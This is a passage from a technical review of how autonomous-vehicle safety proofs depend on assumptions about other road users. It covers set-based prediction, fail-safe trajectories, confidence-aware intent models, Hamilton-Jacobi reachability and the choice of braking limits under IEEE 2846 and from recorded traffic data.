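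The software handles the duty to leave the ego vehicle a safe distance differently from the other rules, by cutting a zone around the ego vehicle out of the other car's reachable set. Without this duty, a faster car in the next lane could always end up directly in front of the ego vehicle, which could then hardly ever prove that staying in its own lane was safe. The software calculates the zone from stopping distances, much as RSS does, and must err on the small side, because too large a zone would remove lawful movements.

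The size of the zone increases with the ego vehicle's assumed reaction time, so a slower ego vehicle requires a stronger assumption about how much room merging drivers will leave. *SPOT* uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the 2020 default is one second. If both cars travel at 14 m/s, brake equally well and do not accelerate, this change raises the required gap from about 4 metres to 14. A driver who merges ten metres ahead would therefore break the later rule, despite complying with the earlier one.

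If engineers leave a rule out, the sets become larger and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously, but the guarantee still holds. They can start with a few rules and add more later. A rule is dangerous if it is stricter than the law or than what people do.

### Always having a way to stop

Koschi's thesis reprints *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a 2020 article by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff that turns the predictions into a complete driving method. An ordinary planner, which may use machine learning, proposes an *intended trajectory* several seconds long. The predicted sets grow so quickly that they would usually block its later part. A safety layer therefore checks only the first short piece and adds a *fail-safe trajectory*, which continues smoothly from the end of that piece and brings the car to a standstill in a safe place.

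Pek and colleagues sketch a proof by induction that the ego vehicle never causes a collision:

1. The ego vehicle starts parked in a place where it can remain.
2. It drives off only when it has a first piece and a fail-safe trajectory that both stay clear of every predicted set.
3. While it drives, the safety layer checks the next proposal. If that passes, the ego vehicle switches to it.
4. If no new proposal passes in time, the ego vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

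At every moment the car is on a path that the software has already checked against all lawful movements by other road users. Nobody has to prove anything about the planner, which is a great advantage if the planner is a neural network. The map has to mark areas where stopping is forbidden, and the fail-safe trajectory must end outside them, for instance in the right-hand lane well away from a junction. Such a rule would count against a stop just past a freeway ramp, like the Waymo's on US 101, even though the not-at-fault definition accepts it.

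The proof treats a car stopped in a safe place as safe indefinitely. Any road user who hits it has broken a traffic rule, so the guarantee does not cover the collision.

### When someone breaks a rule

The software uses *constraint management* to account for road users who break rules. In each planning cycle, it compares every road user's measured state with the assumed limits. If one has broken a limit, the software changes that limit only for that road user.

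When a driver exceeds a numerical limit assumed in the prediction, the software raises that limit to the measured value plus a margin. Suppose a driver is doing 18 m/s where the speed limit is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). By default, the software multiplies the speed limit by 1.2, which allows for speeds of up to 16.7 m/s. It raises this factor to about 1.4, so the reachable set includes speeds of up to 19.4 m/s. The software drops other rules entirely when a driver breaks them. If a driver crosses into the oncoming lane, the set spreads over the lanes in both directions. If the driver leaves the road, only the limit on acceleration remains. A larger set leaves the ego vehicle less room, and if its fail-safe trajectory runs through the set, it looks for a new one.

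This works well for a driver who speeds steadily, because the software has time to detect the violation, but it works badly when the first violation is also the dangerous one. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are each travelling at 14 m/s on a two-lane road, and the oncoming car drifts over the centre line when they are 30 metres apart. Until then, the oncoming car's reachable set excluded the ego vehicle's lane. Even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide about 1.3 seconds later, with the other car still doing 14 m/s. The old fail-safe trajectory does not help, because the software checked it only against lawful driving. The ego vehicle has to swerve, if there is room.

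Koschi and colleagues describe a case in which the ego vehicle approaches a crossing at 13.8 m/s while a pedestrian walks towards the crossing against a red light. The software determines that the pedestrian can no longer stop at the kerb, extends the pedestrian's reachable set into the road and plans a path around it through the lane to the left. Half a second later the pedestrian is on the crossing, and the ego vehicle can avoid a collision only by swerving. If another vehicle occupies the left lane, a collision is unavoidable. At 12.5 m/s, less than 5 km/h slower, the ego vehicle could have braked instead.

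Another paper in Koschi's thesis calculates how long a car can wait before it must leave its planned path to avoid a crash. In three simulated scenes, the estimates were 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 seconds. If the prediction stops assuming a traffic rule only after that time, it is too late for the car to avoid the crash.

The abstract of the thesis nevertheless says that safety is not compromised when people violate traffic rules. This is true of legal safety, since a rule-breaker is by definition the cause of the accident, but not of physical safety. The 2020 paper is more careful, and recommends that the car switch to reducing the severity of a collision once it can no longer avoid one.

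Users can also drop a rule in advance. Pek and colleagues suggest that near a school, the operator might assume that any child could cross the road. The ego vehicle is then ready for the first violation, but it has to drive more slowly even past children who stay on the pavement.

### Hidden road users

A set-based prediction needs a starting state, which the sensors cannot supply for someone behind a parked truck. Koschi and Althoff therefore place *phantom* road users along the edge of what the ego vehicle can see, wherever a real one could emerge and affect it. A phantom car on a crossing road may have any speed from zero to the assumed maximum, and a phantom pedestrian may walk in any direction. In the ego vehicle's own lane ahead, the phantom is a stationary object, because that is the worst case. The software then predicts the phantoms' movements the same way it does for detected road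 users.

In a simulated Munich intersection with a sensor range of 33 metres, the method created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The speed limit was 50 km/h, so a phantom vehicle could travel at 60 km/h and cover the 33 metres in two seconds.

Like RSS, the method must assume a maximum speed for traffic it cannot see. Constraint management cannot correct this assumption, because the software has no measurements of a hidden vehicle. If a driver speeds toward a blind corner at 80 km/h, the software can detect this only once the car comes into view.

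Phantoms can also make the ego vehicle too cautious, because many of them could not be there. If the ego vehicle saw an empty street a second ago, a car can be hidden there now only if it could have entered unseen. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, use this to rule out phantoms. They sample possible hidden positions, speeds and past movements, trace each one back in time, and discard it if it would have passed through space that the sensors had seen to be empty.

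They tested this on eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Increasing the memory from one earlier frame to 20 reduced the number of hidden candidates by 18% on average, and by 5% to 35% in individual scenes. The reduction was largest where the ego vehicle's movement had opened up the view.

The team then searched for the hidden vehicle that would cause the most trouble even if the ego vehicle responded as well as it could. In six of the eight scenes, the search found a vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle on its planned path, but the ego vehicle could avoid each one by changing its plan. In the other two, it found no vehicle that would cause a collision.

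This is useful for finding weak points in a planner, but it doesn't give a guarantee. The method discards a position when no sampled history fits it, but a real driver may have done something that wasn't sampled. A set-based proof could rely on such a memory only if the calculation covered every possible history.

### Road users who block one another

The basic method predicts each road user separately, so it may predict that a fast car will drive through a slow truck ahead of it. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, remove the part of the follower's predicted set that lies beyond the leader's. They do this only on roads with one lane in each direction, because on wider roads the follower can usually overtake.

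In one of their simulations, a stationary obstacle blocks the ego vehicle's lane on a rural road. A truck approaches in the other lane at 8.3 m/s, followed by a car at 28 m/s. On a slippery road, where every vehicle can accelerate and brake at only 2.5 m/s², the ego vehicle has no safe way around the obstacle if the software predicts the truck and the car separately. If the software limits the car's reachable set to the road behind the truck, the ego vehicle can get past. On a dry road, this step removes little more than the length of the truck from the set. Koschi and Althoff conclude that the step helps substantially only in some cases, and suggest using it when there is computing time to spare.

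The gain also depends on the questionable assumption that the driver behind the truck will not use the oncoming lane to overtake it. That driver is going more than three times as fast as the truck and so has a strong reason to overtake. If the driver does pull out, constraint management restores the part of the set that the calculation had excluded, but by then the ego vehicle may already be beside the obstacle.

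### Tests on recorded traffic

If a recorded movement leaves its predicted set, the limits are too tight. Koschi and Althoff report that in earlier checks on 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, every recorded path stayed inside its set. The pedestrian data came from 11 people recorded from a moving car and 389 filmed on a street in Zurich. The pedestrian check tested only the limits on speed and acceleration, and only for people who were walking. It does not measure how often pedestrians run or step into the road unlawfully.

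A harder test followed in March 2019, when the team drove a BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleissheim and Munich. The software predicted the movements of other road users live, in 29,818 planning steps. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving, so Koschi and Althoff later tried to compute, for each step, a safe new path that the ego vehicle could have taken. They found one in all but a few situations. In the failure they describe, the software had no information about right of way, so it allowed for an oncoming car turning across the ego vehicle's lane. This fits the claim that the software is more cautious when a rule is missing.

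They also counted how often constraint management had to change a limit.

| Assumption | Motor vehicles | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | 0.03% | 0.59% | 6.91% |
| Speed | 0.21% | 0.27% | 5.83% |
| No reversing | 2.01% | 0.27% | – |
| Staying in permitted lanes and on the road | 2.27% | 31.07% | – |

Measurement errors or gaps in the map caused most of these apparent violations. One cyclist, for instance, was riding where the map showed no bicycle lane, which probably helps explain the 31%. The percentages also seem to be based on counting the same road user again at every planning step, since 90,779 motor vehicles is far more than anyone could meet on four such drives. The share of road users who broke a rule at some point may therefore be higher.

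Koschi and Althoff consider their starting values reasonable because the average violation was slight. That is fair for motor vehicles, where the measured accelerations above the limit of 8 m/s² averaged 9 m/s². For pedestrians, the limit was 1 m/s² and the average violation was about 1.7 m/s², which is large relative to the limit.

The table has no figures for giving way, because the drives supplied no data on priority, or for leaving the ego vehicle enough room, because the software does not count breaches of the safe-distance rule. Drivers neglect these duties when they cut off a Waymo or take its turn at a stop sign. We can also learn little from the drives about blocked views, because the software treated everything within a fixed rectangle around the car as visible and placed phantoms only at the rectangle's edge.

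In an earlier test in November 2018, a different BMW did drive itself, at 2 m/s in a parking lot. When a pedestrian blocked its way, it could not verify a new path, so it followed the previous fail-safe trajectory to a stop. It started moving again after the pedestrian left.

Pek and colleagues tested the whole method on more difficult city traffic, recorded from a BMW and replayed on a computer. In one scene, the ego vehicle had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car and a cyclist. It stopped before the junction, waited until the cyclist had passed, and completed the turn before the oncoming car could arrive. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average.

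They repeated the test with three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. The safety layer prevented collisions even with that planner, though it once had to brake at 6 m/s². This is strong evidence that the safety layer does not depend on a good planner. It is weaker evidence about how other people behave, because the recorded road users could not respond to the simulated car.

In another scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone walks into the road, and the ego vehicle slows in time. But the researchers had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian beforehand, so the prediction already included the pedestrian crossing the road while they were still on the pavement. The result shows that the method can handle a jaywalker it has been set up to expect. To test constraint management, the researchers would have had to start with the normal rules and see whether the car could still stop.

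## Narrowing the prediction with a model of human intent

A set of all lawful movements includes many that hardly anyone would choose. A driver on a clear road may brake hard for no reason, and a pedestrian may turn back halfway across a crossing. The further ahead the software predicts, the more space these movements take up. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Volvo safety system that computes everywhere its own car could be within the next half-second and checks for objects there. The system works only below 35 mph, because at higher speeds this area is so large that the system would keep interfering with the driver.

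Designers shrink the sets by adding an *intent model*, which predicts a person's actions from an assumed goal or preference. The software removes the actions that the model rates as unlikely, so the ego vehicle no longer has to allow for them. This makes the behavioural assumption stronger, because the proof no longer applies if someone takes one of the removed actions.

### Yield or go

Much of this work uses the *noisily rational* model, in which people usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. A number $Q(u)$ gives the value of each action $u$ to the person, and the probability of the action is

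$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Suppose a driver is waiting at a side road as the ego vehicle approaches. Yielding has a value of 0, and going has a value of −2 because it risks a crash. The driver goes with probability 0.12 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the software removes every action with a probability below 0.2, it removes "go" in the first case and plans as if the driver will certainly wait. In the second case it keeps "go", so the ego vehicle must be ready to stop. The software removes "go" when $\beta$ is above about 0.7.

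The cut-off should depend on the number of actions. With six equally likely actions, each has a probability of about 0.17, so a cut-off of 0.2 would remove all of them in a case where the software should keep them all.

Someone also has to specify how much a person values each possible action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a walking person wants to reach a goal by the shortest path, so a step has a lower value the longer it makes the journey. For drivers, *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines speed, comfort, lane position, progress and collision avoidance, with weights fitted to recorded driving.

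Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues prefer to call it *model confidence*, a measure of how well the model explains the person's current behavior. Someone who walks around a puddle is acting rationally, but looks irrational to a robot whose model omits the puddle.

### Updating the goal and the confidence

The software starts with a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each combination of a confidence $\beta$ and a goal $\theta$. After each observed action, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

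$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta,\theta) \propto P(u \mid \beta,\theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta,\theta)$$

In the side-road example, suppose the software assigns a 90% probability to $\beta$ = 1 and 10% to $\beta$ = 0.1. The averaged probability of "go" is 0.15, so the software leaves "go" out of the set. Then the driver edges forward, which counts as "go". This action is almost four times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1, so the probability of that value rises from 10% to 30%. The averaged probability of "go" rises to 0.22, and the software puts "go" back in the set.

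The software is slower to react to a change in behaviour when the driver has been predictable for a while. After seeing a driver yield five times, it needs three observations of the driver going before it restores "go" to the prediction. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by letting the belief drift back towards an even spread between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. They also track only about ten values of $\beta$ to keep the update fast. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the update.

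The same rule makes a goal more probable when the person moves towards it. If the person is heading somewhere not on the list, no listed goal explains the movement well, and the belief shifts to low values of $\beta$. The software can therefore detect that its list is incomplete without identifying the missing goal.

### From likely actions to an unsafe region

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* uses the other road user's remaining actions to compute a region to avoid. In Tian and colleagues' version, the calculation starts from all the states in which the two vehicles collide and works backwards in time. A state is unsafe if, whatever the ego vehicle does, the other road user has some permitted response that leads to a collision within the planning horizon.

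Let $\ell(x)$ be the clearance between the vehicles in state $x$, which is zero or negative in a collision. Let $V(x,\tau)$ be the smallest clearance between time $\tau$ and the end of the horizon if the ego vehicle does its best to avoid a collision and the other road user does the worst thing possible. Then

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}+\max_{u_e}\,\min_{u_o\in U_o}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_e,u_o),\;\; \ell(x)-V\right\}=0$$

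Here $u_e$ is the ego vehicle's action, $u_o$ is the other road user's, and $f$ describes how the two vehicles move. The max-min term describes how $V$ changes at each moment as the ego vehicle acts to increase it and the other road user acts to decrease it. The $\ell(x)-V$ term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current clearance, so a collision partway through the time horizon counts. The unsafe region is the set of states where $V$ is zero or less. When the ego vehicle reaches the edge of this region, a safety controller overrides the planner and takes the action that achieves the maximum.

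The intent model affects only $U_o$, the set of actions the other road user may take. If the software removes actions from $U_o$, the unsafe region shrinks and the safety controller intervenes less. If confidence falls, the software restores those actions and the region grows.

The equation usually takes too long to solve while driving. Tian and colleagues solve it in advance for many limits on the other driver's actions and look up the closest match. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) train a neural network that approximates the solution in about four milliseconds for any limits within its training range. A strict proof would also need a bound on the network's error.

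### Tests with people on foot

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone that had to cross the same room. The drone rejected any path with an estimated collision risk above 1%. They compared a drone that updated its confidence in its model of human intent with two whose confidence stayed fixed, one high and one low.

All three drones did about equally well when the person walked straight to a known goal. When the person walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the updating drone usually kept further away from the person than the others did and arrived sooner. When the person went to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances from the person, but the updating drone arrived several seconds earlier.

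These results suggest that updating can improve both safety and speed, but the recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people never do. The 1% figure is also optimistic because, to save time, the software treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the software calculates 0.9%, although the total could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone keeps replanning as it gets new information.

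*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses probabilities only to separate likely human actions from unlikely ones, and then treats all the likely ones as equally possible. In its main example, the robot's model included two goals a person might walk to, but the person headed for a point midway between them. A standard Bayesian predictor assigned too little probability to the middle path, and the robot collided with the person. Under the new method, walking straight ahead still counted as likely, so the robot went around the person. Tests with a real wheeled robot and a human participant confirmed this.

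They also state that the set is sure to contain the person's path when the person takes only actions that are likely enough under their true goal, and every such action is also likely enough under the software's current belief. Nobody can check these conditions while the robot is moving, because the person's true goal is unknown.

The same mathematics shows how long learning can take. In one example, the software starts by assigning a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when the person is actually walking almost straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90% probability to the correct behaviour. It takes longest when the person keeps walking 15 degrees off course. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 150 metres in 11 seconds.

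### Tests in traffic

Tian and colleagues assume that the other driver either leads, and expects the ego vehicle to adapt, or follows, and makes room for it. The software estimates the driver's role and the model confidence. It then assumes that the driver's acceleration and steering over the next two seconds will stay within the most extreme values found in any sufficiently likely movement.

They simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver, in a roundabout and on a highway. The table shows how often the safety controller intervened, first when it allowed for every physically possible action by the other driver and then when it allowed only for likely ones.

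| Simulated driver | Roundabout: all actions | Roundabout: likely actions | Highway: all actions | Highway: likely actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as the model expects | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Acts roughly as it expects | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, with constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these encounters ended in a collision. With the distracted driver, confidence in the model fell and the software went back to allowing for almost anything the driver might do. When the researchers switched off the confidence estimate and made the software rely completely on the model, the ego vehicle collided with the distracted driver in 25% of the roundabout encounters. This is good evidence that an intent model without a confidence estimate is dangerous. But the distracted driver ignored the ego vehicle throughout, which gave the software time to detect the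 problem. A driver who begins to make room and then changes their mind would be a harder test.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The intent model made the unsafe regions much smaller, but people still drove into them in some encounters. Even regions based on the accelerations the drivers later used were stricter than real driving. An intent model therefore removes only part of the excess caution.

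Nakamura and Bansal applied the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a range of accelerations and steering movements. When confidence falls, their software widens the range. They chose two recorded scenes of a kind rare in the data. In both, the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 21 m/s.

In one scene, another driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the confidence estimate, the ego vehicle detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped comfortably. Without it, the ego vehicle detected the danger only at 10 metres, braked as hard as it could and still hit the other car. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign, and the ego vehicle detected the danger at 48 metres with the estimate and 6 metres without it.

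The gain of about two seconds is impressive, but the researchers had tuned the lowest permitted confidence by hand to make the car do well in these same two scenes. They also kept only the middle 7.5% of the predicted distribution for each action, to match the size of sets that others had obtained by sampling. A driver who acts outside that range may still stay within the predicted region, because harder and gentler actions partly cancel out, but no proof covers such actions.

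### Sets learned from recordings

Other researchers derive the set directly from recorded movements, without assuming that people act rationally. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues collected 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a driving simulation. They define an *empirical reachable set* as the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the recorded paths. Their software computes separate sets for drivers who stay in their lane and drivers who change lanes. The researchers then checked how many new paths stayed inside these sets.

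| Share of recorded paths in the set | New paths inside: staying in lane | New paths inside: changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% |

A set built to contain 90% of the old paths contained only about 70% of the new ones. Some of the gap may come from the software misjudging whether a driver was about to change lanes. Treating the 90% as a safety level would have been seriously misleading.

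Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, had eight people steer a simulated vehicle out of another's way, and built five sets of increasing size to predict their paths. The four smaller sets each contained between 75% and 78% of the paths. Only the largest, which allowed for any possible steering, contained them all. This is partly because participants could only go straight or turn as sharply as possible to either side, so when the software predicted the wrong choice, widening the predicted range a little did not help.

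In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) sorted recorded paths of pedestrians at an intersection in Tianjin into *behaviour modes*, such as crossing to the left or crossing illegally. Their software predicts where a pedestrian might go using only the recorded paths in the same mode. The researchers prove that the predicted set of positions contains every position the pedestrian could reach. The proof assumes that the software identifies the mode correctly, that all the recorded paths are labelled correctly, and that those paths include the most extreme behaviour in that mode.

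For predictions more than three seconds ahead, the sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91% of the time, so the theorem's premises failed in about 9% of those predictions. Much larger sets that ignored the modes contained the true position about 98% of the time. The researchers used simple labelling rules and expect better ones to help.

### Waiting until the intention is clear

The ego vehicle can also delay its decision until it has more information. In *contingency planning*, the plan starts with a stretch that is safe for all the intentions considered, then splits into a separate continuation for each. The split must not come before the software has determined which continuation to use.

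Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, studied a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, where an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. They used a reachability calculation to find the longest time the software could need to reach 90% confidence in the driver's intention, and split the plan at that time. The table gives average simulation results. The ranges cover starting beliefs that were right, wrong or neutral, and a negative distance means the cars overlapped.

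| Plan | Distance left to the ego vehicle's goal | Closest distance between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for both intentions throughout | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| Split after 0.33 seconds | 5.1 to 6.1 m | −1.55 to 0.19 m |
| Split after the longest learning time | 2.3 to 5.3 m | 0.54 to 0.58 m |

Splitting too early caused crashes. Waiting for the calculated time avoided them on average, and the car still got further than it did with full caution. But the calculated time is a worst case only among drivers who have one of the two intentions and act on it in a fairly likely way, so it does not cover a driver who sets off straight ahead and then stops in the junction.

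*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns the set of possible accelerations for each human driver while the ego vehicle is driving. It starts with an assumed set and enlarges it whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside it. The ego vehicle always has two plans that begin the same way. One is efficient and assumes that others will keep their present velocity. The other avoids everywhere a driver could reach using accelerations in the set.

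For a manoeuvre of fixed length, Yang and colleagues prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, one will exist until the end and the ego vehicle will not collide. The theorem holds only if the set is already large enough that nothing a driver does during the manoeuvre would enlarge it. For continuous driving, they also assume that drivers will not be excessively irrational or hostile beyond the planning horizon.

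Designers can avoid relying on the learning by including the worst possible accelerations in the initial set. But updates only enlarge the set, so they then have no effect, and the ego vehicle drives as cautiously as it would without an intent model.

### What the guarantee covers

A Hamilton-Jacobi unsafe region guarantees that an ego vehicle starting outside it can avoid a collision until the end of the planning horizon. The guarantee assumes that the other road user takes only actions that the software kept, and that the sensors and the equations of motion are accurate.

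The cut-off determines which actions the software keeps. In the side-road example with $\beta = 1$, a cut-off of 0.2 excludes the driver going, which has a predicted probability of 0.12. This leaves about one encounter in eight outside the guarantee, even if the prediction is exactly right. A lower cut-off would cover more encounters, but would also make the ego vehicle slow down more often.

The speed of the update matters too, and even an instant update can come too late. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s and is 15 metres from the waiting driver's path when that driver pulls out, accelerating at 3 m/s². The software restores "go" immediately. The ego vehicle takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 19 metres to stop. It reaches the other car's path after 1.2 seconds, still travelling at about 8 m/s, when the other car is already two metres into the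 road. Restoring "go" enlarged the unsafe region immediately, but the ego vehicle was already inside the enlarged region.

Low confidence means that a person's recent actions do not fit the model. The ego vehicle can respond by being more careful, even when the reason is unknown. But a confidence estimate, like constraint management in set-based prediction, reacts only after a person's first surprising action. A driver stopped at a stop line may be waiting or about to go. Riley Rojas, who says she takes a Waymo's turn at stop signs, may well give no sign that she is about to do so until she pulls out.

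Designers can protect against this by keeping certain actions in the set however confident the software is. If the software had always kept "go" for a driver waiting at a side road, the ego vehicle in the example would have had to slow to 12 m/s by the time it was 15 metres away, and could then have stopped just in time.

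## Choosing the limits and checking them against traffic data

Most behavioural assumptions contain a number, such as 8 m/s² for the hardest braking by the car ahead. The proof is valid whichever number the engineers choose, but their choice determines how often the assumption is true on real roads and how much room the ego vehicle needs.

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle responds within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². The RSS distance rule then gives these gaps:

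| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 12 m/s² | 30.3 m |
| Instant stop | 47.0 m |

The extra following distance required by a more cautious braking assumption grows with the square of the speed. Raising the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 5 metres at 20 m/s and 11 metres at 30 m/s.

### Where 8 m/s² comes from

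Intel's *Parameter Discussion* takes starting values for the company's open-source RSS software from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, which gives 4 m/s² for minimum braking and 8 m/s² for maximum braking. Intel describes all its values as open to discussion and regulation. The 8 m/s² maximum is a convention about normal driving. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and doubts that anyone could or should hold drivers to less than their brakes allow.

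The gap also depends on how the ego vehicle responds and brakes, so it is not by itself a measure of how cautious this assumption is. Intel's default ego vehicle responds in one second, may accelerate at 3.5 m/s² in that time and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs a gap of 66 metres, three times the gap in the running example, although the assumption about the front driver is the same. German drivers customarily keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 36 metres at this speed. A car with the better brakes of the running example could allow for the front driver braking at 12 m/s² and still follow more closely than that.

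Intel derived its limits on sideways acceleration and braking from the requirement that two cars be able to pass each other. A car two metres wide in the middle of a three-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side. If the other driver takes two seconds to respond, accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² for that time and then braking at 0.8 m/s² uses up exactly that half metre. Intel chose these values to let traffic flow, not because drivers had been observed to keep to them.

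### What IEEE 2846 requires

The *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), or IEEE 2846, from the engineering body IEEE, sets out the minimum list of assumptions that developers must consider. An overview from three months before the standard was published (IEEE, 2022) defines *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

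That definition has no threshold. Braking at 10 m/s² and sprinting across a road both occur at measurable rates, so somebody still has to decide which rates are high enough to matter.

The overview describes seven scenarios. In each one, the working group identified the quantities that could bring another road user closer to the ego vehicle, and the standard requires developers to consider a limit on them. These are examples:

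| Scenario | Quantities with a limit |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | maximum braking |
| Driving next to one | maximum sideways speed and acceleration, maximum response time |
| Driving between two | for the one behind: maximum acceleration, minimum braking, maximum response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | maximum speed, maximum rate of turning, maximum response time |
| Oncoming road user | maximum acceleration, minimum braking, maximum wander within the lane |
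| Intersection, others visible | maximum and minimum braking, maximum rate of turning, maximum response time |
| Intersection, others hidden | maximum braking, maximum acceleration forwards and sideways, maximum rate of turning |

IEEE 2846 expresses every limit as a symbol, and a manufacturer or regulator has to supply the number. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard does not specify how the numbers should depend on where the vehicle operates and how its makers intend it to behave.

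The limits also concern only motion. The intersection scenarios mention drivers who violate the right of way, but a developer could set every limit in the table correctly without knowing how often other drivers fail to yield to the ego vehicle.

The working group also reviewed 30 documents that report measured values. For pedestrians, the top speeds range from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection, about as fast as the world's best sprinters. The set-based prediction software from Munich uses 2 m/s by default. Developers can find candidate limits in a literature review, but they have to choose between them.

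According to the IEEE working group, the 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, still covers a minimum set of assumptions for a set of scenarios and excludes errors in perception and prediction. The advice on numerical values is in a separate document, IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025). It covers finding values that suit the situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating the choice. Developers validate a set of values by analysing how the safety model behaves with them and comparing the results with their performance objectives. This is sensible engineering, but it mainly tests whether the car drives well with a given limit, so a limit can pass even if other drivers often exceed it.

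### The few numbers in regulation

In January 2022, IEEE could find only two regulatory precedents for limits on what other road users are assumed to do. German rules allow a developer to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². This is an assumption about how other vehicles behave, and it is stricter on the ego vehicle than the driving-school figure.

The other precedent is the 5 m/s² threshold in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. This threshold applies to the automated vehicle's own braking, and the regulation counts any demand above it as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE, however, presents it as a definition of what is reasonably foreseeable. An engineer who mistook the figure for a limit on the front car's braking would calculate a gap of 7 metres in the running example.

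The UN regulation also has a general requirement that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, point out that the regulation quantifies neither term. The regulation ties "preventable" to what a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid in simulation, and a 2022 amendment includes two models of such a driver. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose a method for determining which collisions are reasonably foreseeable.

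### Reading a limit off recorded traffic

De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, start by choosing how often other drivers may exceed the assumed limit. They use 63 hours of recordings from a car in which 20 experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times.

1. They counted how often the situation arose. A vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour.
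2. They chose an acceptable rate, for example one excess in ten hours.
3. They fitted a curve to the recorded braking and read off the value that drivers would exceed at that rate. At one in ten hours, this is the hardest 0.5% of the events.

They did this with two kinds of curve.

| Accepted rate of excess | Curve fitted to all events | Curve fitted to the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
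| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

These figures are averages over a whole braking manoeuvre. With the smooth change of speed that the study assumes, the peak is about 1.6 times the average. For a limit exceeded once in 100 hours, the first curve implies a peak of about 8.5 m/s² and the second about 5.3 m/s². The limit derived from the same recordings can therefore be above or below the usual 8 m/s², depending on the statistical method.

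Once in 100 hours is also far too often for a safety proof. The second method has a formula that extends to rarer events:

$$b = u + \frac{s}{k}\left[\left(\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{k}-1\right]$$

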